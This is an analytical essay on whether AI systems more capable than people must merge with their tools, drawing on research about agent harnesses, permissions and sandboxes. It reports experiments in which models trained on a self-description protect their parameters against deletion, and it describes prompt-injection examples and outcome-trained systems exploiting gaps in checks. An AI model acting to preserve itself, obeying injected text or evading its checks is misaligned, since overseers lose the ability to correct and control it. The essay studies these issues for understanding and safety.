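# Must AI systems more capable than people lose the boundary between themselves and their tools?

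## What the boundary is and what "necessary" could mean

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in steps, with a trained model choosing many of them. The model is a neural network, usually a large language model, that takes in text or images and produces text. Ordinary software around it supplies information, carries out the actions specified in its output and keeps records. In coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a programmer can still identify which parts are the model and which are the surrounding software. But when an agent repairs a program, it is unclear whether the repair was done by the model alone or by the model together with its tools. Similarly, a limit on the agent's actions may be in the software, in the model's training, or in both.

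Some researchers expect these lines to fade as AI systems exceed human ability, and some of them think the systems can't reach that level of ability unless the lines fade. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which line they mean and how strictly we define "necessary".

### How an agent fixes a failing test

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, both describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that builds the model's input, runs its tool requests, stores its memory, enforces permissions and determines when to stop. A tool is anything the system can call on to compute, look up or change something, such as a search engine, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or another model.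 Usage is not settled. Hugging Face calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding" and keeps "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires four things to be present while the task runs: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the model's input; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

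Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the loop inside Claude Code, gives the example of a programmer who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains code, and the tests are small programs that check whether that code behaves correctly.

The harness acts first, because the model has no access to the request until some software hands it over. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this stage for OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a list containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A server then turns the list into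 a single prompt.

The model reads the prompt and writes a request to run the command `npm test`. The request is only text in an agreed format. The model cannot run a command, so nothing has happened on the programmer's machine yet.

Next the harness checks the request against its permission rules. In Claude Code a rule can approve a tool in advance, block it, or require someone's approval, and a rule can be as narrow as "only commands that begin with npm". If a rule blocks the request, the harness sends the refusal back as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Here the rules allow the command, so the harness runs it and appends the output (three failures) to the conversation.

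The harness then queries the model again. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness must supply the history each time, and Codex resends all of it. On the second pass, the model outputs a request to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and a new test run, and all three tests pass. On the fourth, it writes a short message that the bug is fixed, with no tool request, and the loop ends.

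The work ordinarily stops when the model makes no tool request, so the model's output determines when the work ends. A programmer can also set the harness to stop after a certain number of rounds or amount of money spent. A cap of two rounds would have halted this job before the edit. Anthropic sets no cap by default.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the history of a long job nears that limit, the harness replaces older material with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Early instructions can be lost in the process. Claude Code replaces the older material with a summary. In Codex, Bolin explains, the shortened history includes an encrypted item that is meant to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of what came before and that the programmer cannot read. Information passed from one step to the next in a form outsiders cannot read is called opaque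 state, and it makes an agent harder to inspect even when every part of the harness is visible.

### One stream of text

The programmer's request, the contents of auth.ts and the output of the tests come from three different places but reach the model in one stream. Labels mark where each passage came from, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others, but the labels are also part of the stream. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a passage's source more from its style than from its label.

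This arrangement makes prompt injection possible, in which a tool's output contains text that looks like an instruction and the model wrongly follows it. For example, the model should treat a comment in the test file saying "delete any test that fails" as information about the file, but it may treat it as an order. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve the application. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which hostile data also passes for a command. Database engineers solved that problem by making the engine keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them, because it only predicts the next piece of text, so he doubts that anyone will fully remove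 the weakness. He advises using fixed rules outside the model to limit what the system can do.

So at least one boundary that people commonly assume, between what the user asked for and what the agent happened to read, does not reliably exist inside the model. Something outside the model has to enforce that boundary if it is to hold.

### Four boundaries in one task

"The boundary between a system and its tools" can refer to at least four boundaries, and all of them appear in the repair of auth.ts.

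| Boundary | The line it draws | In the test repair |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Between decisions inside the trained model and decisions by the software or people around it | The model picks which files to read; the harness sets the cap on rounds |
| Capability | Around the parts that count when someone says "the system can do this" | The model alone cannot run a test; the model with a shell and an editor repaired the file |
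| Self-model | Between the system and the things it uses, in the system's own representations | The shell may figure there as part of the system or as something it uses |
| Authority | Around what the system may act on, which also fixes who answers for its acts | The agent may edit files in the project folder and needs permission elsewhere |

Two descriptions of the control boundary seem to contradict each other, but both fit the example. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) states that the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves reasoning entirely to the model, without the harness checking its judgment. In the example, the harness fixed the available tools (a shell, a file reader, an editor), and the model chose among them. No line of the harness's code specified that the test file was worth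 opening.

Sainburg and Weinreb (2026), in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, offer more exact terms. They call the interface between the trained model and the engineered software around it the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division of mind from body, though they use the phrase to describe a design, not to make a claim about minds. Control of functions such as permissions, stopping, memory and error recovery is exogenous where those functions sit outside the trained model and endogenous where they sit inside it. The terms apply to each function separately, and one function can have both kinds of control at once. In the test repair, for example, the model ends the work by no longer requesting tools, while a cap on rounds would end it from outside.

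Approval of actions is a less clear case. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an "auto" mode in which a classifier, itself a trained model, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode. The classifier is separate from the model that does the work, so control over approval is still exogenous. But its decisions are much harder to predict than those of a written rule, which a person can read.

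The capability boundary matters whenever someone reports what a system can do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, notes that changing the harness can improve an agent's performance even when the model stays the same, a pattern also seen in benchmark results. So when someone says "the model" repaired a file, "the model" is shorthand for the model and its harness together. Philosophers have similarly asked whether a notebook that someone relies on can be part of that person's mind. The view that it can is called the extended mind thesis.

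Authority also has layers. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes a sandbox, which limits what the agent's actions can reach, from permissions, which set what the agent may do within those limits without asking. Either can fail while the other works. A sandbox may also cover only some tools. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

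### How one boundary can blur while another holds

Control can move into the model without any change in authority. A developer might train a model on thousands of repair jobs until it handles retries, note-taking and stopping without any rules for them in the harness. Sainburg and Weinreb describe this kind of drift as already under way in tool-using agents. The tool-request format and the sandbox could stay the same. Someone reading the harness's code would see the same interface, but could explain less of the system's behaviour from the code.

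The limits of an agent's authority can also become unclear while the model, the loop and the division of control stay the same. For example, a user might grant an agent permission to edit a project's files and also set a seemingly precise rule that approves any command beginning with `npm`. Because `npm test` runs whatever code those files tell it to run, the two permissions together allow much more than either does alone, and the user may not have noticed. A sandbox would still confine the damage, which is one reason to keep the sandbox and the permission rules as separate layers.

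The self-model boundary can move while everything else stays fixed, and there is experimental evidence of this. Hao and Ho (2026) write in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that a language model has no natural, unique boundary of the self. The word "I" in a model's output might refer to its trained parameters, the process now running, or the whole series of models it belongs to. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six such framings from other researchers, including the model together with its surrounding system.

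Hao and Ho tested whether the choice has consequences. They trained separate copies of each of five openly available models, giving each copy 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs that stated one account of what "I" refers to. They filtered out any statement of a preference, intention or value. Then they gave each copy written scenarios, such as a proposal to delete its parameters or a choice of what to carry over into a new deployment, and counted the answers. They report that copies tended to protect whatever the training had named as the self. For instance, a copy trained to identify with its parameters nearly always ranked them first among the things to carry over, which the original models rarely did.

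The direction of that effect is more reliable than its size. The rates for individual models in the paper's appendix do not average to the gains in its main text. For the copies trained to identify with their preferences, the main text reports more resistance to having those preferences replaced, but the appendix shows slightly less.

Another version of the training described the model as its parameters together with the tools, access and memory it acts through, and said that if it lost some of these, what remained would be "you, diminished". Copies trained this way put their tools among the three things to keep in 74% of answers on average, compared with 53% for copies with other self-descriptions and 81% for the original models, which had no such training. On this measure, describing the tools as part of the model did not make it more likely to keep them than it was before the training.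 The difference from the original models was larger when the models helped to prepare training data for a successor. Depending on the model, between 39% and 92% of answers gave extra weight to examples in which an assistant counts its tools as part of itself, compared with 2% to 15% for the original models. These results come from choices in short written scenarios, so they leave open how an agent with real tools would act over a long job. But they establish that a developer can use text alone to change where a model's self-description draws the line between itself and its tools, without changing the harness, the permissions or the set of tools.

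### Three senses of "necessary"

*Strict necessity* is the claim that any AI system more capable than people must have a blurred boundary between itself and its tools. A single such system with a sharp boundary would refute it. Proving it requires an argument about every possible design. A survey of current products would not be enough, however many had blurred boundaries.

*Necessity for performance* is a weaker claim. On this view, a system with firm boundaries could exceed people but would do worse than a comparable system without them. Testing this takes a controlled comparison of the same system with and without an enforced boundary, to measure how much performance, speed or money the boundary loses. The loss may be large for some tasks and close to nothing for others. Sainburg and Weinreb give a reason to expect some loss. Everything that passes between model and harness has to be put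 into words or structured text, which may leave out information that matters for steering an action. Yet they do not claim that agents must come to resemble brains, which have no such division, and they list as an open question whether keeping control outside the model limits capability.

*Necessity through incentives* is the prediction that present incentives will lead people and companies to blur the boundary, whether or not engineering requires it. A company might give up a boundary because customers dislike approving every command, even if doing so doesn't improve the finished work. This claim can be true even if strict necessity is false. It is also the only one of the three that a law or an agreement among companies could make false.

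The strict claim implies a version of the performance claim, because if every superhuman system has blurred boundaries, any system with sharp ones is less capable than some system with blurred ones. The performance claim does not imply the strict claim. Much of the confusion in arguments about "inevitable" integration arises because people cite evidence of a performance loss, or of a market trend, as support for the strict claim.

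### What "more capable than people" covers

"More capable than people" also has at least three readings. The narrowest is that a system is better than people at one task. A pocket calculator meets that standard, and the boundary between it and its user is clear. Strict necessity is therefore false on this reading for all four boundaries.

Being better than people at most tasks is a much higher standard, and most of the disagreement concerns it. Such a system would have to work for long periods in settings its designers did not foresee, with tools they may not have chosen, so it is easier to see why fixed rules around the model might get in the way. A fair comparison with people also has to put the capability boundary in the same place for both. If the agent has a shell and a search engine, the human programmer should have them too, because otherwise the result partly measures the benefit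 of having those tools.

The last reading takes organisations as its standard. A hospital can treat patients that no single doctor could, through division of labour, written records and rules about who may prescribe what. Multi-agent systems already use some of these methods. In Claude Code, a main agent can hand a subtask to a second agent, which starts with a fresh conversation and sends back only its final answer, so each works without the other's full history. An organisation can exceed any one person's abilities while keeping firm internal limits on control and authority. But those abilities belong to no single member, so anyone who means this kind of superiority has already drawn the capability boundary around the whole group. The remaining dispute is about where decisions are made, what each part may access or change, and what the system represents as itself.

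### The four positions

One group thinks that more capable systems must merge the model with its tools, so that memory, the choice of actions and the correction of errors become parts of one learned system. A second group thinks designers may be technically able to keep the boundary, but expects competition to make companies drop it if it makes their products slower or more expensive. Those who draw on the extended mind thesis argue that there was never a clear boundary between a thinker and its tools to lose. Defenders of designed boundaries think people can build systems more capable than themselves while keeping goals, permissions and the power to act outside the model.

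## The view that greater capability requires merging the model with its tools

The engineering case for merging starts with the text channel between model and harness, which can lose information important for steering an action. The channel is good enough for a short job like repairing auth.ts, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* gives reasons to expect problems in longer tasks and less predictable environments, starting with a comparison to brains.

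### Brains put control first

Nervous systems evolved to regulate a body's actions as feedback on those actions arrives. Even a bacterium does a simple version of this, steering up a chemical gradient by sensing as it moves. In animals with brains, this regulation has layers. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep posture and breathing steady, loops through the basal ganglia help select among competing actions, and the cerebellum corrects movements for delay and noise. The cortex adds predictions that improve control by biasing these older circuits without replacing them.

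Developers built language-model agents in the opposite order, as Sainburg and Weinreb point out. They first trained a network to predict text, then attached tools and a harness so that its predictions could cause actions. This order has advantages. People tend to write things down after they have worked them out, so a model trained on text starts with knowledge that a system learning by trial and error would acquire slowly and at great expense. Because the model's requests to its tools pass through a readable format, developers can also log, check and block them.

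Keeping the model separate from its harness creates what Sainburg and Weinreb call the symbol bottleneck. In a brain, signals about confidence, bodily state and the size of the last error constantly reach the circuits that choose actions. In an agent, such signals reach the harness only if the model writes them out. If something in the model's internal activity marked its edit to auth.ts as a guess, a harness that decides whether to retry by counting failed tests would never receive that information. Engineers could add a field for confidence, but they would first have to know that confidence matters, and the same is true of every other variable that keeps a long task on course.

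A related problem is wrapper sensitivity, where small changes to a prompt template, a tool description or the format of stored memory can change an agent's behaviour even when the task stays the same. A model may also look weak because its harness is poorly suited to it, and a minor fix may then cause a jump in performance that nobody evaluated beforehand.

Calibration is the remaining problem. A model that learned mostly from records of other people's actions has seen few consequences of its own actions, so it may describe a recovery procedure fluently and still misjudge whether it will work with a particular tool on a particular machine. Such errors compound. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. The calculation assumes that no mistakes are corrected along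 the way, which is why learned recovery matters so much to this argument.

The comparison with brains supports widening the channel between model and harness at least as well as it supports removing the boundary. Brains have many internal divisions. Neurons in the spinal cord, for example, manage muscles without any information about where the animal is going, and each layer keeps its own internal state and learns by its own rules. But the parts of a brain don't communicate through a narrow, text-like channel. Codex's encrypted compaction item is arguably a small step toward a wider channel, though outsiders cannot read it.

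### Three places to put control

Sainburg and Weinreb sort current designs into three pathways according to where control sits.

| Pathway | Where control sits | Expected gain | Main liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people, institutions and strict software limits | Planning, checking and forecasting without a system that keeps acting on its own | Persuasive or badly calibrated advice; people who stop checking it |
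| Cartesian agents | Divided between the model and an engineered harness | Quick gains from adding tools; limits and logs that developers can adjust | Wrapper sensitivity, the symbol bottleneck, errors that compound over long jobs |
| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the learned system | Steadier autonomous work where feedback is plentiful; less dependence on harness details | Harder to constrain or audit; more autonomy, so more depends on the system's goals |

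Claude Code and Codex are Cartesian agents. Comprehensive AI Services and Scientist AI, two proposals for leaving the power to act with people, are bounded services. Research on the integrated pathway includes MuZero and Dreamer, which learn an internal model of their environment and use it to choose actions, and robot-control models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movement.

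According to the engineering case, the integrated pathway will prevail wherever the work is long, open-ended and full of feedback, but it hasn't yet. Sainburg and Weinreb give practical reasons: it is hard for a system to learn a usable model of surroundings it can only partly observe, varied interactive data is expensive to collect, and a system without separate modules is harder for developers to steer or verify. These obstacles explain a delay, and they could weaken as methods improve.

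### Training the harness's rules into the model

Developers can move towards integration without a new architecture by keeping the model and the harness and training the model on what happens when it uses tools.

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) surveys this shift and defines its two ends. The model's policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the rule by which a network with parameters $\theta$ picks its next output. In a pipeline agent, the action is $a = f_{pipeline}(\pi_\theta)$, where $f_{pipeline}$ is handwritten logic that shapes and constrains what the model produces. In a model-native agent, the agent's policy is the model's policy, so $\pi_{agent} \equiv \pi_\theta$. The survey traces this shift in planning, tool use and memory. For memory, earlier systems left compaction to outside software, while MemAct, a more recent method, makes managing the model's input a tool that the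 model learns to call.

Reinforcement learning drives the change. Sang and colleagues explain that imitation couldn't do so alone because it needs complete examples of the work, and nobody can afford to pay people to write out every search, dead end and revision behind thousands of research reports. Reinforcement learning needs only an environment where the model can try things and a way to score the outcome.

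Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, applied it to a single tool, a code interpreter, on competition mathematics. They started from written solutions, replaced hand calculations with snippets of code and their output, and discarded every solution that ended in a wrong answer. Training on these examples gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, a basic habit of writing code. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model's output paused whenever it finished a block of code, and a sandbox ran the code and added the result or error message to the model's text. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned −1. The reward did not depend on whether or when the model used code, or on whether the code ran.

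The trained model solved 67.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a selective American mathematics contest. A model trained with reinforcement learning but no interpreter solved 40.0%, and one with the interpreter but no reinforcement learning solved 40.9%. On the 2025 contest, the three figures were 49.3%, 36.7% and 34.5%. During training, the share of answers containing code rose to nearly 98%, and the code appeared earlier in them, while the average answer shrank from about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 6,000. The model also began to fix its own code after error messages, although no one had written a rule telling it to.

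On the 2024 problems, removing the tool lowered performance about as much as removing the training. After training, the model decided when to compute, but the computation still ran in the sandbox. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may also come from better general mathematical reasoning, since the same reward improves both reasoning and tool use.

A reward this simple suits a single tool and problems with one right answer. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) argues that it gives too little guidance when a model has to choose among several tools and fill in the settings for each, and proposes finer-grained rewards for that case. These rewards bring back human judgement about good tool use, but they apply it through training rather than as a readable rule in the harness.

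Companies now do something similar in their products. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presents the model as the company's first trained to work across several context windows by compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes harnesses as containing assumptions about what Claude cannot do alone, which become outdated as models improve. It gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit. Engineers added resets to the harness to address this, then had to reconsider them for Claude Opus 4.5.

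McAteer generalises from cases like these to a cycle in which models learn to do something the harness used to do, and engineers then delete the code or instructions for it. He cites an Anthropic employee who said the team had recently cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt. The cut is only indirect evidence that the model has taken over those functions, since some of the deleted instructions may never have been much use.

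### A direct test of absorption

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, tested whether a model can learn to do what a whole specialised harness does for it. They chose spreadsheet work, tasks across several simulated apps, and a chemistry problem in which the system works backwards from a product to possible ingredients. For each, they improved a specialised harness over several rounds by adding tools, rules and notes. They then ran a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, under a minimal harness whose only tool was a shell. A second agent read the guidance from the specialised harness and reviewed every step the small model proposed. It let good steps through and made the smallest correction it could to the rest. Ye and colleagues trained the small model on the corrected records, then removed both the reviewer and the specialised harness.

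After training, average success without the specialised harness rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% that the untrained model reached with it. The trained model also used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task. The guidance seems to have mattered, not just the extra training. When Ye and colleagues directly compared sources of training examples, the guided reviews led to a score of 30%, while alternatives such as a stronger model's own attempts led to 3% to 15%.

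This is good evidence that learned habits can replace a lot of harness code, though the final system still needs a harness to run the shell commands. The training method matters a great deal for safety because it turned a rule in the specialised harness that blocked risky actions into a warning to the reviewer, who could then correct the small model. After training, there is no reviewer or block, so avoiding those actions depends on whatever tendency the model picked up. Across 28 behaviours that the specialised harness had produced and the original model lacked, the trained model recovered 82.3% on average. That is a strong result for a working habit, such as checking a spreadsheet before finishing, but it would be a poor one for a prohibition.

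The benefit of a specialised harness also varied with the strength of the model and the type of work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, the harness added one point on spreadsheets and 16 points in chemistry, but lowered the score in the simulated apps by the equivalent of one scenario out of 56. A strong model may gain little from a harness in one domain and a lot in another, so it seems doubtful that the need for a harness will steadily disappear as models improve.

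Skills absorbed into the model may not transfer well to other harnesses either. Ye and colleagues cite a controlled study of coding agents by Le and colleagues (2026) in which changing the harness at test time affected performance more than changing the training method did. Training on feedback from several harnesses did not help the model work in an unfamiliar minimal one. If these results hold generally, reinforcement learning can make a model depend on the harness it trained with, so the model remains sensitive to its wrapper.

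### Systems that rewrite their own harness

The boundary between a model and its tools can also move in the other direction. Improving an agent's harness can improve the agent, and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes how a capable coding agent can diagnose and patch its own harness.

Feng, Karten, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, describe a system that does this in the middle of a task, with the model's parameters frozen. It can change four parts of its harness:

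- the system prompt, which holds the current strategy
- a memory of facts and suspected rules, each with a confidence score from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed)
- a library of "skills", which are reusable Python programs
- a set of subagents for separate jobs

The model edits memory, skills and subagents through ordinary tool calls. A separate model call, the Refiner, periodically rereads the record of events and revises all four parts without restarting the task. In earlier tests on Pokémon Red and Emerald, the system started with no game-specific tools and reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-built harness.

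The newer test used 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to discover the rules. *Continual Harness* scored 20.54% and cost $774 to run. Hermes, another harness that can save skills, scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hermes completed more levels, 70 against 64, but it used far more actions, which lowered its score. The difference came largely from reuse. In *Continual Harness*, 62% of the actions came from saved skills. Hermes used 86% of its tool calls to run code, much of it written once and thrown away, and almost none to save skills or memories.

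The comparison is flawed because the two systems had different action limits. *Continual Harness* stopped a game once it had used more than five times the human number of actions on a level, whereas Hermes could continue to 10,000 actions. The reported averages of 1.48 and 15.3 times the human number therefore exaggerate the difference, because no level that *Continual Harness* completed could count much above five. The same rule partly explains the lower cost. Each game also ran only once. Still, saved skills are a plausible source of a real advantage.

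A saved skill falls on the exogenous side of the control boundary because it sits in the harness, but the model wrote it. A programmer can therefore no longer assume that a rule in the harness reflects a person's decision. But the programmer can open and read the skill, which nobody can do with a habit stored in a network's parameters. The arrangement also allows mistakes to persist. Feng, Karten and their co-authors acknowledge that misleading evidence can enter the system's picture of a game, and that the method works best with strong models.

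Other designs limit the rewriting. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model analyzes its failures and proposes small edits to its harness, but it cannot change its own parameters or the evaluator. An edit takes effect only after passing regression tests, which check that it hasn't broken something that worked before. *Prime Agent* (2026) has a base prompt that no edit can alter and keeps a history of changes so that someone can undo a bad one. People therefore write the rules about rewriting even where the system writes most of the rest. In *Prime Agent*, the record of this work also serves as training data for later models, so a skill that begins as code in the harness may end up in a later model's parameters.

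### Reasoning and tool use as one decision

A more abstract argument for merging is that thinking and using a tool are the same kind of choice. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) develop this argument, which they call Theory of Agent, in *Agent Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary*. At each step, a single policy chooses the agent's next tool from the set $T = T_{int} \cup T_{ext}$, based on everything that has happened so far. Internal tools, such as reasoning and reflection, rearrange information the agent already has. External tools, such as a search engine, bring in new information or change something in the world. Wang and colleagues suggest training models on "next-tool prediction", much as developers now train them to predict the next token.

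Under their rule, the agent estimates the probability that it can finish the task by reasoning alone. If the estimate is at or above some threshold $\alpha$, it keeps reasoning, and otherwise it calls an external tool. For example, a model asked whether Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers shouldn't search if it already has the answer.

Behind the rule is an idea of effort. Wang and colleagues divide the effort that a task requires into an internal and an external part and write

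$$E_{int} + E_{ext} \ge E^*,$$

where $E^*$ is the smallest total with which any policy succeeds. They conclude that tools cannot remove the difficulty of a task and can only shift where the agent deals with it. The inequality is true by definition, because no successful policy can use less than the minimum. It gives no evidence about how easily effort moves between the two sides, and for some tasks it can't all move inward. Before anyone runs the tests for auth.ts, a model can predict the outcome, but the outcome itself isn't in its parameters.

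So the theory puts reasoning and tool use under one decision-maker but still distinguishes between them. Wang and colleagues write that their view is "not a claim that reasoning and acting are identical", and they define a "knowledge boundary" between what an agent can reliably do alone and what requires outside interaction. They also argue that an agent that hands over problems it could solve itself will fail to improve at those problems. That concern would apply to ReTool's model, which wrote code in almost every answer and received no penalty for needless calls.

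### Two readings of the bitter lesson

Many forecasts of merging draw on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued from the history of AI that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. A handwritten harness builds in a lot of human knowledge, such as when to retry and which tool suits which job. Sainburg and Weinreb cite the essay when they predict that learned control will replace engineered control unless someone deliberately works to prevent it.

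Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, draws a different forecast from the same essay. He says researchers in the first half of the 2020s took Sutton to mean that only the network was worth improving. He thinks this was sensible at the time, but that networks are now so capable that people underuse them, and clever work on the surrounding software can be worthwhile again. He expects the language models of the near future to be what people now call scaffolds, meaning harnesses with the network inside them.

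Zhang's argument depends partly on reviving an older definition of a language model as any probabilistic function from text to text. This definition covers a network plus the code around it. It also covers his own Recursive Language Models, in which a network can call itself from inside an interactive programming session to handle inputs far longer than it could otherwise take in. Zhang offers the forecast as an intuition and says that only time will tell.

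If he is right, the word "model" will cover both the network and the code, but they will still be separate parts. The capability boundary would widen to include both, while the control boundary might not move at all. Sainburg and Weinreb expect companies to sell the model and harness as one product, with the two still separate inside it but the line between them hidden from customers. Sutton's essay doesn't require a single network either. It is more an argument against handwritten rules than against harnesses, and it lists search as well as learning among the methods that scale with computing power. Software outside the network can run a search.

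### Is there a ceiling on control from outside?

Sainburg and Weinreb stop short of saying that agents must merge with their tools. They call the cut between model and tools "a design decision" and leave open whether keeping it limits capability. They also say that training does not by itself remove the cut. A model could learn entirely from the results of its own tool use and still work behind a firm boundary, as long as the harness controls the permissions, the memory format and the stopping rules.

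This claim is compatible with their prediction that training will weaken the cut, because training can move some functions into the model and leave others outside. ReTool moved the timing of tool calls into the model and left execution outside. *Harness-Zero* moved a larger set of working habits and left a shell and a minimal loop. Neither required the model to take over everything to perform better, and *Continual Harness* improved performance while keeping the parameters fixed. None of these systems is more capable than people at most tasks, so they can't reveal a ceiling that would appear only at that level.

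The evidence therefore supports necessity for performance, but only for parts of the control boundary. Fixed rules about when to call a tool, how to recover from an error or what to keep from a long history probably hold capable models back in some kinds of work, and a system that learns these things will often do better. Showing strict necessity would require an argument that no arrangement of outside control could ever match an integrated system, and nobody in this literature gives one. Sainburg and Weinreb name a result that would weaken even the performance claim: agents with a strong cut that work reliably over long tasks, whatever the details of their harness. Their prediction of drift is closer to necessity through incentives, because it is about what developers will do if nothing stops them.

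The case for merging has little bearing on the self-model boundary, because a model can learn to time its tool use very well whatever its self-description includes. On authority, the case supports keeping a boundary. McAteer expects models to absorb almost everything in the harness, but he makes an exception for permissions: "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." A permission is useful because someone other than the agent can enforce it, which isn't true of a learned habit of asking first. Sainburg and Weinreb add a reason to keep such limits as control moves into the model. A system trained hard on outcomes may learn to exploit gaps in the checks around it, and limits outside the model can at least restrict what its actions affect, though they cannot ensure that its goals are right.

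## The view that competition will remove the boundary even if engineering does not require it

Limits outside the model last only as long as a company keeps them, and the company may earn more without them. This argument developed years before language-model agents existed, in a dispute over whether powerful AI needs to act at all.

### A tool that only shows its plan

Holden Karnofsky made an influential case that engineering does not require removing the boundary in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that its staff took for granted that such an AI would be an agent. He used "agent" to mean any program that carries out the action it scores highest, and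 "tool" to mean a program that only displays the result. His "tool" is therefore the whole AI system, not something the system calls on, such as a shell.

His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the user to take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as starting with the same calculation. Given a fixed set of data $D$ and a measure of success $P$, the program finds

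$$A^* = \arg\max_A P(A; D),$$

the action $A$ with the highest score. A tool then displays $A^*$ with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent executes it. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all existing software. He suspected that intelligence in general involves the same two steps, though he was not highly confident of it.

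He also answered two objections that later became central. The first was that a system may have to collect data before it can score its options well. Karnofsky replied that a tool can recommend collecting more data and explain why, and that people can let it skip steps of human review once experience in a particular area shows they are unnecessary. The second was that people will build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that this would call for security measures against people who launch unsafe agents, not for research into giving agents friendly goals. Neither reply rules out a gradual loss of the boundary. Under the first, people could bring it about by removing one review at a time, for reasons that make sense in each case.

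### Why approval by a person loses out

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent essayist Gwern argues that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs on both cost and intelligence.

The first economic reason is that customers prefer outcomes to advice. A driver would rather be at the destination than have good directions to it. The second is that a person who approves each step slows the whole process, and takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps get faster. Gwern thinks this delay would be crippling in high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second. The third is that the person's checks become less useful as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions.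 By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Chess is a favourable case for this argument because every game has a clear result and a lost game does little harm. A company that lets an agent make payments may learn of a mistake only after the money is gone. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the competitive pressure to remain.

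### Thinking as something to act on

The technical part of the essay claims that agents will be better even at answering questions. Gwern offers a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing but report, so every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. If $\Pi_{tool}$ and $\Pi_{agent}$ are the two sets of strategies and $V(\pi)$ is the value of following strategy $\pi$, then

$$\Pi_{tool} \subseteq \Pi_{agent} \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{agent}} V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{tool}} V(\pi).$$

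Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and a long enough future to benefit from what it learns by exploring.

The same inequality holds for any restriction on anyone. It would prove that an accountant with access to clients' bank accounts is at least as good as one without. It compares the best possible strategies, but training finds imperfect ones. Unless $V$ counts the damage from mistakes, the inequality also omits the reason for the restriction. The two sides can also be equal, so evidence is needed to show how large any advantage is.

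Gwern gathers that evidence from choices that a learning system can make about its own work:

- during a computation, which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to continue before answering
- during training, which examples to learn from next and how much to adjust the network after each
- in collecting data, which new examples to ask for
- in design, how many layers the network should have, along with other settings that engineers usually pick
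- in the outside world, which experiments to run

A system that chooses its data well can need far less of it. On a simple problem that Gwern cites, letting the system choose its examples reduces the number needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Suppose a glue fails above some unknown temperature. Finding that temperature to within a thousandth of the possible range takes on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only about ten if each test splits the remaining range in half.

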